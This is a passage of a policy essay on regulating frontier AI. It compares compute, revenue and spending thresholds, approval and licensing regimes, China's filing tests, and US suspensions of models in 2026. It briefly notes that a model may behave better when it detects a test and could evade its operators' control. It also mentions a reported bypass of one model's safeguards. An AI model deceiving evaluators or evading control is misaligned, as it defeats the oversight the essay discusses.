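| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large | The same, plus revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months | $7 billion and $12 billion | Yes |
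| FRONTIER Act, very large | The same, plus revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion in 36 months | $7 billion and $12 billion | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million and at least $500 million earned from the system last year | About $420 million; most of $4 billion | Almost certainly |
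| Digital Services Act | At least 45 million monthly EU users of an online platform or search engine | 60 million assistant users | Yes, if enough of them use a function that qualifies |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | More than $1 billion a year on AI development | $4 billion a year on average | Yes |

### Changing one figure at a time

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which preserves much of the larger one's ability. Suppose Company A had never trained its big model and instead distilled one from another company's published model, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Company A would no longer be a frontier developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Its $12 billion of spending wouldn't matter, because both higher tiers of the FRONTIER Act include only companies that have passed the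 compute test. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover it either, since the training would cost only about $7 million. The DSA and a pure spending trigger would still apply, and the Commission could still designate the model.

A recital of the AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data in a model's training total, so the operations the larger model used to generate examples would count. It is less clear whether the operations used to train the larger model should also count.

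More realistically, Company A would keep its big model and sell the distilled one alongside it. The company would then stay in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but the small model would not be a "frontier model", so the safety framework that the bill requires would not have to cover it. The pharmacy may well choose the small model because it is cheaper, and so might most of the other 20,000 business customers.

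Now suppose Company A publishes the weights of its big model, and its assistant's EU audience falls to 5 million because people use copies run by other companies. The compute and spending tests still give the same result, but the audience is now far below the DSA threshold. The AI Act's count of registered business users also stops being useful, since nobody has to register to use a downloaded file. Others can now modify the model by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Separate rules on modification determine whether someone who does this becomes a provider.

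Another gap is that revenue tests can miss a start-up that spends heavily but earns little. If Company A had revenue of only $5 million over three years and nothing else changed, the EU presumption would stay the same. Under SB 53 the company would still be a frontier developer but no longer a large one, and the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't apply. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the FRONTIER Act for fixing a June draft under which a lab without revenue had no obligations, however much money it had raised. The fix works for the lowest tier, but the higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so this company would stay in the lowest tier even after spending $12 billion. Dropping the revenue test seems better than requiring either revenue or spending, which would put a carmaker that trained one large model in the top tier because of its car sales.

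Coverage rules can easily miss unreleased models too. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to third parties, although it followed the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's compute test applies as soon as training begins.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and set them to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient training. These instructions conflict because, if training becomes more efficient, developers can build a dangerous model with fewer operations, and keeping that model covered would require lowering the compute threshold.

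Suppose the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. After one year, another company could match Company A's current model with 10²⁶ operations, which is not "more than" 10²⁶. After three years it would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵, a ninth of the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold without a new act of Congress. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises this limit, and the Canary Institute wants the official to be able to lower the threshold but not raise it, instead of the reverse.

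There is also a case for raising thresholds, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross a fixed line, including some that are far from the most advanced. The EU already has this problem. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months, and the Commission had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A threshold needs to rise over time if the law targets the most advanced models, but fall if it targets a fixed level of danger. The FRONTIER Act targets a fixed level of danger but only allows its threshold to be raised, presumably to stop officials from extending their reach to small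 companies. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds in either direction.

### Regulating models or regulating companies

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, start with OpenAI's o1 to show how a training-compute threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and trained it to reason before answering. It performs better when it has more computing power for that reasoning, but a training threshold doesn't count computing power used after training. The much smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, yet it could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan would largely avoid this problem by covering companies instead of models.

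They also doubt that legislators can define training compute well. A definition would have to settle whether a run that fails and restarts counts twice, when training ends if a model keeps learning while customers use it, and whether a new model is covered if it is built on a cheaper design that a covered model discovered. Each question can be answered, but states may answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

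Their strongest point, in my view of the evidence the weightiest, concerns risks that no single model carries.

Rules about the properties of individual models don't address some important risks. A company might guard a valuable training method badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might also be more dangerous than one large model that exceeds the regulatory threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, and contrast both with drugs, which rarely become more dangerous after they are made. A company-wide rule also avoids arguments over when an update becomes a new model, since the company could report important new capabilities at regular intervals.

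One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. But the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", so a directly owned subsidiary might not count on a literal reading. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it would leave a serious gap if a court read it literally.

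The California report reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month earlier, finding generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in the current AI landscape. Other defenders of compute value it as a first filter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that filtering by compute keeps the burden small, because only a few companies can do the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that capability tests can miss unknown dangers, so regulators should use compute as the trigger and test results to adjust it. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts using compute to select models for closer attention, but not to govern them after training.

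The usefulness of a compute threshold as a filter depends on how well compute still predicts ability. When companies improved models mainly by training them on more data with more chips, regulators could roughly predict the next advance from those inputs, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). That has become harder. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to get advanced capabilities below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a model more computing power when it answers. However, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that large gains in performance have usually required about ten times more training, so a company that wants to go well beyond an open model would need enough compute to build its own.

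The evidence shows more clearly that compute can mislead than how often it does. It also suggests that compute is more reliable for identifying companies than for ranking models. OpenAI, which made o1-mini, was also training much larger models, and distillation always needs a larger model to copy from. This favours a compromise in which one large model brings a company under the law and the duties then cover all the company's risky activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, but many of its duties still apply only to frontier models.

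The regime should cover any company that meets either the compute test or a spending test. Then Company A could not leave the regime by distilling someone else's model while still spending $4 billion a year. The spending test would add few companies, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. It would not cover a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, and they admit they have no good answer to that case. The EU can designate a model below the threshold, which at least gives an authority a way to act if someone notices the model in time.

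## Requiring approval before release

A law that covers Company A must specify what the company has to do before it releases a new model to customers. Under the mildest rule, the company has to send the authority a letter, while under the strictest it cannot release the model until officials have tested and approved it. A rule's legal label is a poor guide to how strict it is, as China's registration of lending platforms showed. A better test of a bill is whether an official can delay a release by not acting.

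### From notification to approval of each model

Under a notification rule, the provider tells the authority about a model and can proceed without waiting for approval. The AI Act's two-week notice works this way. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Mark Warner, would go further by giving the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Companies that run power grids and other critical infrastructure could also test the model against their own systems. The provider would receive security guidance in return but would not have to follow it.

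Registration adds a legal condition that a provider must file before it releases a model. Warner's bill also includes this condition, through a registry at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its fines start at $100,000 a day, which would cost Company A $36.5 million a year, or less than 1% of its revenue. The clause on fines for late access seems to contain a drafting error. The fine runs for every day the model is on sale without the NSA's "voluntary" guidance, so a provider already in breach would have to withdraw the model or wait for the NSA to write that guidance.

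Third-party certification makes release depend on a private body's approval. EU makers of higher-risk medical devices choose and pay such bodies. The French company PIP kept its certificate for years while it filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had checked the company's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to inspect devices or make surprise visits. PwC's reports on Facebook had much the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers resemble certifiers, but developers wouldn't have to wait for their approval before a release.

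A licence for the company works like a banking licence or Uber's licence in London. It suits dangers that arise before a model is released, such as theft of its weights, and lets the company launch several models under one licence.

Requiring approval of each model is the most demanding option, because the company must repeat the process for each one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for the United States, defines approval regulation as a ban on marketing a product, and sometimes on developing it, until a regulator explicitly approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Losing a company licence would still do more damage than losing approval for one model, because it could stop all the company's products at once.

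### An approval, step by step

Suppose Company A wants to train a successor model with 10²⁷ operations. An authority could use the procedure outlined in *Certified Safe*, which adapts the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, though it would have to fill in many of the details.

Before training begins, Company A submits an application describing the planned model, the timetable, the abilities it expects at each stage and its security measures. The regulator then decides whether to authorise the training run. Review starts this early because a thief can steal a model before its release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, adds that companies often use new models internally, or test them on contractors, well before launch. It also notes that the US already requires special certificates for flying experimental aircraft and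 makes most laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens register and accept inspections.

During training, the company and the regulator agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. One requirement might be that the model gives an untrained person no more help in attacking a water utility than public sources do. The company could give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare their plans for attacking a mock utility. It would also test copies of the model saved partway through training, so it can catch unexpected results before training ends.

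After training, Company A runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results. If the regulator only read the company's reports, it would repeat the FTC's mistake with Facebook. It should rerun at least a sample of the experiments itself, with the safeguards both on and off, since attackers will try to remove them.

Regulators need a standard for deciding whether to approve a model. In the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An approval law could borrow that test, but Company A would then have to guess how officials will weigh cheaper legal advice against a small chance of mass death. With a fixed pass mark, companies could better predict the decision, but they could also game the test more easily.

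The rules also need a default for when the regulator misses the deadline. Under the 1938 US drug law, a company could sell a drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, did so by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for approval. For AI, a sensible compromise might let Company A offer the model through its own interface if the deadline passes without a decision, but not publish the weights.

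Approval would come with conditions. *Certified Safe* proposes a "deployment card" that states where and how the company may offer the model, together with instructions for keeping it safe. Company A might have to keep its biology filter running, report attempts to get around it and give the regulator access to logs. The approval should also expire, perhaps after a year, as Uber's short London licences did.

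Revoking approval is the hardest step because 20,000 businesses depend on the model. Revocation would be more credible if the approval required Company A to keep its previous approved model running for a few months, so that the pharmacy could switch back to it.

### Changes that need a new decision

A company may change its model every week. Requiring approval for every update would delay security fixes, but requiring it only for the first release could let the company get a weak model approved and then make it more capable. The FRONTIER Act faces a milder version of this problem because it requires a published report for any "new or substantially modified" model (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

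Requiring approval before release can fail badly, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had the plane certified as a variant of a 1960s design, but it had added software that could push the plane's nose down. During development, it made that software more powerful without making this clear to the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

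A workable rule would ask whether a change could make the evidence behind the approval wrong. Applied to Company A, it might work like this:

| Change | New decision? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting how the assistant formats dates | No, just a record | No test result depends on it |
| Extra training that raises its score on a cyberattack test above the approved level | Yes | The evidence no longer describes the model |
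| Same weights, but new permission to run programs on customers' computers | Yes | Nobody tested it with that power |
| Ten times more computing power for each answer | Yes, unless the tests used that setting | Longer reasoning can add ability without training |
| A small model distilled from the approved one | A short retest | It is probably less able, but its safeguards may be weaker |
| Publishing the weights | Yes | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the file |

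A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device that contains AI when it approves the device, so the maker doesn't need a new approval for each planned change. The plan includes how the maker will test each one. Company A could get its routine updates approved this way. But the update that made its model worse at converting units would probably still count as routine, so an approval system would be unlikely to prevent the wrong dose at the pharmacy.

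### American proposals since 2023

Licensing first reached a large audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a short framework under which an independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. Altman later turned against the idea, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

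Hawley and Blumenthal dropped the licence from their 2025 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), but the bill would still make Energy Department tests compulsory before release. It sets no pass mark, so even if a model did terribly on every test, the developer would get a formal report on the risks and could then release the model. Fines start at $1 million a day, and a year of fines at that rate would equal about 9% of Company A's annual revenue.

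The bill would let the department request any material "necessary to carry out the program", and it does not say when a developer has finished taking part. A slow or hostile department could keep asking for more, and a cautious company would wait. Officials might therefore be able to prevent a release without any formal power to refuse it.

The bill's sponsors also meant the programme to produce evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has made little progress. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed the bill's referral to a committee in September 2025 as the latest action. The idea survives in a broad 2026 U.S. Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn, which has a section with the same headings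 as the bill.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. They would also need approval before releasing each advanced model. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide what counts as "advanced" and could move the threshold over time. The department could also order a dangerous system taken offline or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

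Development of the most powerful systems would stop until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Slow hiring would therefore delay the start of the approval system. A president who opposed the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could do the same by refusing to fund the department.

The permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers superintelligence, which the act defines to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Casar told reporters that nobody was coming to take away ChatGPT, but a court could plausibly decide that the best models of late 2026 already meet that definition.

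The bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The November elections improved its chances somewhat. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. But the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January, win over moderates and probably overcome a veto from President Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight.

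Senate leaders were negotiating a veto over releases instead of an approval rule. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Unlike an approval rule, a veto lets companies release a model that officials have not had time to review.

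### China's filing system

China already reviews AI services before their public launch. Its interim measures, in force since 15 August 2023, cover generative AI offered to the public and exempt research and internal company tools. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that companies make two filings, one for the algorithm with the central CAC and one for the AI service with its provincial office. Officials test a service before they accept the second filing, so in practice this filing works much like approval.

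If Company A and the pharmacy operated in China, Company A would file its model nationally and the pharmacy would register its assistant with the local office. Both would have to display the model's name and a filing or registration number prominently, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The father would then at least know whose model was answering him.

A Chinese technical document of February 2024 set out the assessment in detail, and the national standard that took effect in November 2025 is closely based on it. The document lists 31 risks in five groups, which include threats to state power, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The provider must write three sets of questions and test a sample from each:

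| Questions | Minimum number | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| That the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| That the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last set stops a provider from passing by making the model refuse everything. It includes questions about Chinese history, culture and politics. The provider must also check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable.

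Companies write their own test questions, so officials also test services with questions of their own. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company failed its first attempt and received no clear explanation. The company guessed what was wrong and passed the second time, but the process took months.

The register has still grown quickly. Cui (2025) counts 64 services at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025 and 796 by the end of February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868 services, plus 530 registered apps that use models already on file.

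The Cyberspace Administration of China accepted more than one service a day in 2025, so a government can evidently review AI services in large numbers. The agency publishes lists of the services it accepts, but not of those it rejects, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is.

China's tests mostly measure what a model writes. No pass mark depends on whether the model can find a security hole in a bank's software or help a novice make a pathogen, or on whether it would evade its operators' control. A model that could do all of this could still pass if it gave acceptable answers to the sample questions. China's experience is therefore very weak evidence that a review system can prevent a catastrophe, though it is good evidence that a large one can run.

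### Feasibility, concentration and open models

Anderljung and colleagues favour licensing because penalties come only after harm is done. They would reserve it for AI that could do large-scale damage and that other rules can't control, and in 2023 they thought it could be excessive for the models of the time. Neel Guha and colleagues object in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that an authority can't license models without a way to measure their safety. No agreed test separates safe models from unsafe ones, and government agencies lack the experts to apply one. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, likewise argues that "the tests don't exist yet" and favours licensing private verifiers instead.

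Drug regulation also began with poor tests. The 1938 law required evidence of safety ten years before a British trial of streptomycin helped establish the randomised trial as the standard method of testing drugs. Once companies couldn't sell a drug without evidence, they had a reason to invest in better tests. The same might happen with AI, although the early approval decisions would be fairly arbitrary.

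Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), even though Carpenter wrote a standard history of the FDA. An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug, which has a fixed composition and treats a named disease. Several companies may shape what a model does, and nobody can list all its possible harms in advance. They propose that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation while testing improves. *Certified Safe* supports approval but describes similar obstacles, including the lack of a complete list of requirements and of reliable experiments to check them.

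This objection is stronger for some dangers than others. Testers can already measure whether a model breaks into a practice computer network, but they have no equally reliable test of whether it will deceive its operators, partly because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. In a first approval law, legislators could therefore require a pass only where a repeatable test exists, and ask for disclosure on the other dangers.

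Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic difficulty in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). The same persuasive email can be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why, and evaluators can't determine which by testing the model alone. The argument is convincing for everyday misuse, but less so for a model that can carry out an entire cyberattack by itself, because a great many people could use that ability to do harm.

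Critics also expect licences to protect the largest companies, which can most easily afford the paperwork. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor add that relying on a few companies makes society more fragile, since one flaw can then affect everybody. *Frontier AI Regulation* concedes that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggests subsidies for smaller developers. The cost of compliance probably matters little to the largest developers, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI can pay for a compliance department. It would matter much more if cheaper computing brought universities and start-ups over a fixed threshold.

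Open models are the hardest case for licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing can't contain dangerous AI for long, because training gets cheaper and someone outside the system will eventually build and publish a comparable model. They are probably right. Supporters can reply that a delay is still valuable if people use it to prepare, for example by fixing software before attackers get the same tools. Most of a three-month delay would be wasted if nobody learned what the model could do, so the early access that Warner's bill gives infrastructure companies is more important than it looks.

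### Evidence from drugs and medical devices

The 1938 drug law followed a disaster that testing on a few animals would have prevented. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died before the FDA had recovered the remaining stock, according to *Certified Safe*.

The evidence is less clear for the stricter 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that new drugs worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without them. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed the whole fall to the amendments. He also found little sign that they had kept ineffective drugs off the market. He estimated that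 consumers lost as much as they would have from a 5 to 10% tax on drugs.

Critics challenged both findings. The number of new drugs had started to fall a couple of years before the law passed. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the US with Britain, where the rules had tightened less. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and about threefold in Britain, so regulation probably explains only part of the American decline. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins (1975) disputed Peltzman's method of inferring a drug's benefits from its sales.

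The FDA's review of older drugs is even harder to reconcile with his second finding. The agency re-examined products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to show only that a drug was safe. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 31%. Sellers' reputations had evidently not been enough to keep ineffective drugs out of pharmacies.

Medical devices offer better evidence on who bears the delay. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern studied three decades of FDA approvals for high-risk devices. The first company to bring a new type of device to market waited 34%, or 7.2 months, longer for approval than later entrants. She estimated that this delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. Small companies were also less likely to go first.

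Technical novelty explained little of the difference in approval times. Approvals became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that much of the delay came from officials working out what to ask for. An AI authority could avoid some of this delay by publishing its test methods before the first application arrives. It would have more reason to hurry than the FDA, because an AI model may be out of date within a year, while a heart valve can sell for many years.

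This history supports requiring a quick check for severe dangers much more strongly than it supports requiring full proof that a product is beneficial. A basic test would have prevented the 1937 poisoning. The 1962 rules kept many useless drugs off the market, but they probably kept some good ones off too, and economists still disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

### When a review is worth the delay

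A calculation shows how much damage a flaw would have to cause to justify a review. Suppose a new model brings benefits of $2 billion a month and the review takes three months, so the delay costs $6 billion. Suppose also that 2% of models have a severe flaw and that the review catches 60% of these flaws. The review then prevents the damage from a severe flaw in 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2% of cases. It breaks even if that damage would be $500 billion, because 1.2% of $500 billion is $6 billion.

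A two-week review costs about $1 billion in delay, which lowers the break-even point to about $83 billion if the review catches as many flaws as the longer one.

| Review | Cost of delay | Severe flaws caught | Break-even damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $6 billion | 60% | $500 billion |
| Two weeks | $1 billion | 60% | $83 billion |
| Two weeks, less thorough | $1 billion | 30% | $167 billion |

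If a two-week review catches only 30%, the authority has to decide whether to extend it to three months. The extension would cost another $5 billion and prevent a disaster in another 0.6% of cases, so it is worthwhile only if a disaster would cause more than about $833 billion in damage.

All the inputs are invented, and nobody has good figures for the 2% or the 60%. The $2 billion a month is about six times Company A's revenue, so it is right only if customers gain far more than they pay. It should also include only the improvement over the old model, which customers can keep using in the meantime.

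The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the authority wrongly holds back 5% of safe models for another six months, the average cost of a review rises by about $0.6 billion. The break-even point for the three-month review rises only to about $549 billion, but for the two-week review it rises from $83 billion to about $132 billion, so false alarms make the quick review much harder to justify.

Other factors left out of the calculation favour review. Company A would probably test more carefully if it expected an examination, which would prevent some flaws from ever reaching the authority. Much of the review could also take place during training, when it would not delay release. And the people who would suffer most from a severe flaw may not be the ones who benefit from an early release, so a total in dollars can hide an unfair distribution of harms and benefits.

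Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody can limit the damage after release. If Company A can switch the model off within hours of the first attack, a review would prevent less damage. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can switch it off, so a three-month review is much easier to justify for a model that a company plans to publish than for one it runs on its own servers.

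## Suspending or delaying a model: the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic shut off its two most powerful models within hours, although Congress had never passed a law on suspending an AI model. The same month, officials got OpenAI to hold back a release. Two texts now circulating in Congress would create a specific power for this purpose, with one giving it to the Secretary of Commerce and the other to a judge.

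### An order that disclaimed licensing

Anthropic imposed the year's first restriction itself when it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview. In April it announced that the model could break into major operating systems and applications without human help. It shared the model with only 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch security flaws in their software. When Anthropic wanted to add another 70, the White House objected, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Officials cited national security and questioned whether the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. In early May the government also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

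President Trump then signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order is dated 2 June, though *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) implies that he signed it on 1 June. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide based on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, using a classified test.

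The developer would then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sending it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. An abandoned May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long the public must wait after that.

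The section on the framework ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

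Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific reasons. Officials had told the company verbally about a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) gives a more serious account, in which Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a bypass that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth because the government did not disclose its evidence.

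The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" notice, a confidential way of telling a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The government therefore did literally impose a licence requirement, though for exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two problems with the notice. One is that the rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the notice covered foreigners of every nationality.

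The other problem is that using a model may not count as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is an export only if the technology is "released", and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access isn't a release. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can use enough answers to train a copy. The essay doubts that this argument would succeed, since the same rules exempt compiled software even though a determined rival can reverse-engineer it.

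The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before most lawsuits would have reached a first ruling. Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permitting process without plausible backing in a statute, but the government had a statute to cite, though a doubtful one, and Anthropic obeyed despite disagreeing.

The Commerce Department let a defined set of partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and ended the controls on 30 June (Anthropic's announcement, reproduced in Willison 2026). Access returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

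Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed its plan at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to government pressure.

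### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but wouldn't say what was in it. The June order had classified the test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports an official's view that the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and the official said talks included "many more" companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participants would receive the details.

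Smaller labs objected, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported. In September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The complaint about unfairness is convincing because a company outside the process would have to guess whether its next model was covered and how long a review might take, while a competitor that had read the framework could plan its launch. The public has also lost a source of information. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a report that officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order.

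*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret in mid-October. By then the president had turned to a milder, one-page accord on safety policies, outside evaluations and audits. He and six companies signed it on 29 September, and he described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments requires a company to get the government's consent before releasing a model.

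### Licensing in fact, though not in law

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank, which leans towards the Democrats, concedes that no single step amounts to a licence. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best models, so it had good reason to treat the government's request as more than voluntary.

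The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary, and its legal position is stronger than the think tank's article suggests. The article calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order, but the order's disclaimer covers only the section about the framework, and the order leaves other legal powers intact. Still, a company that fears those powers may not feel free to refuse.

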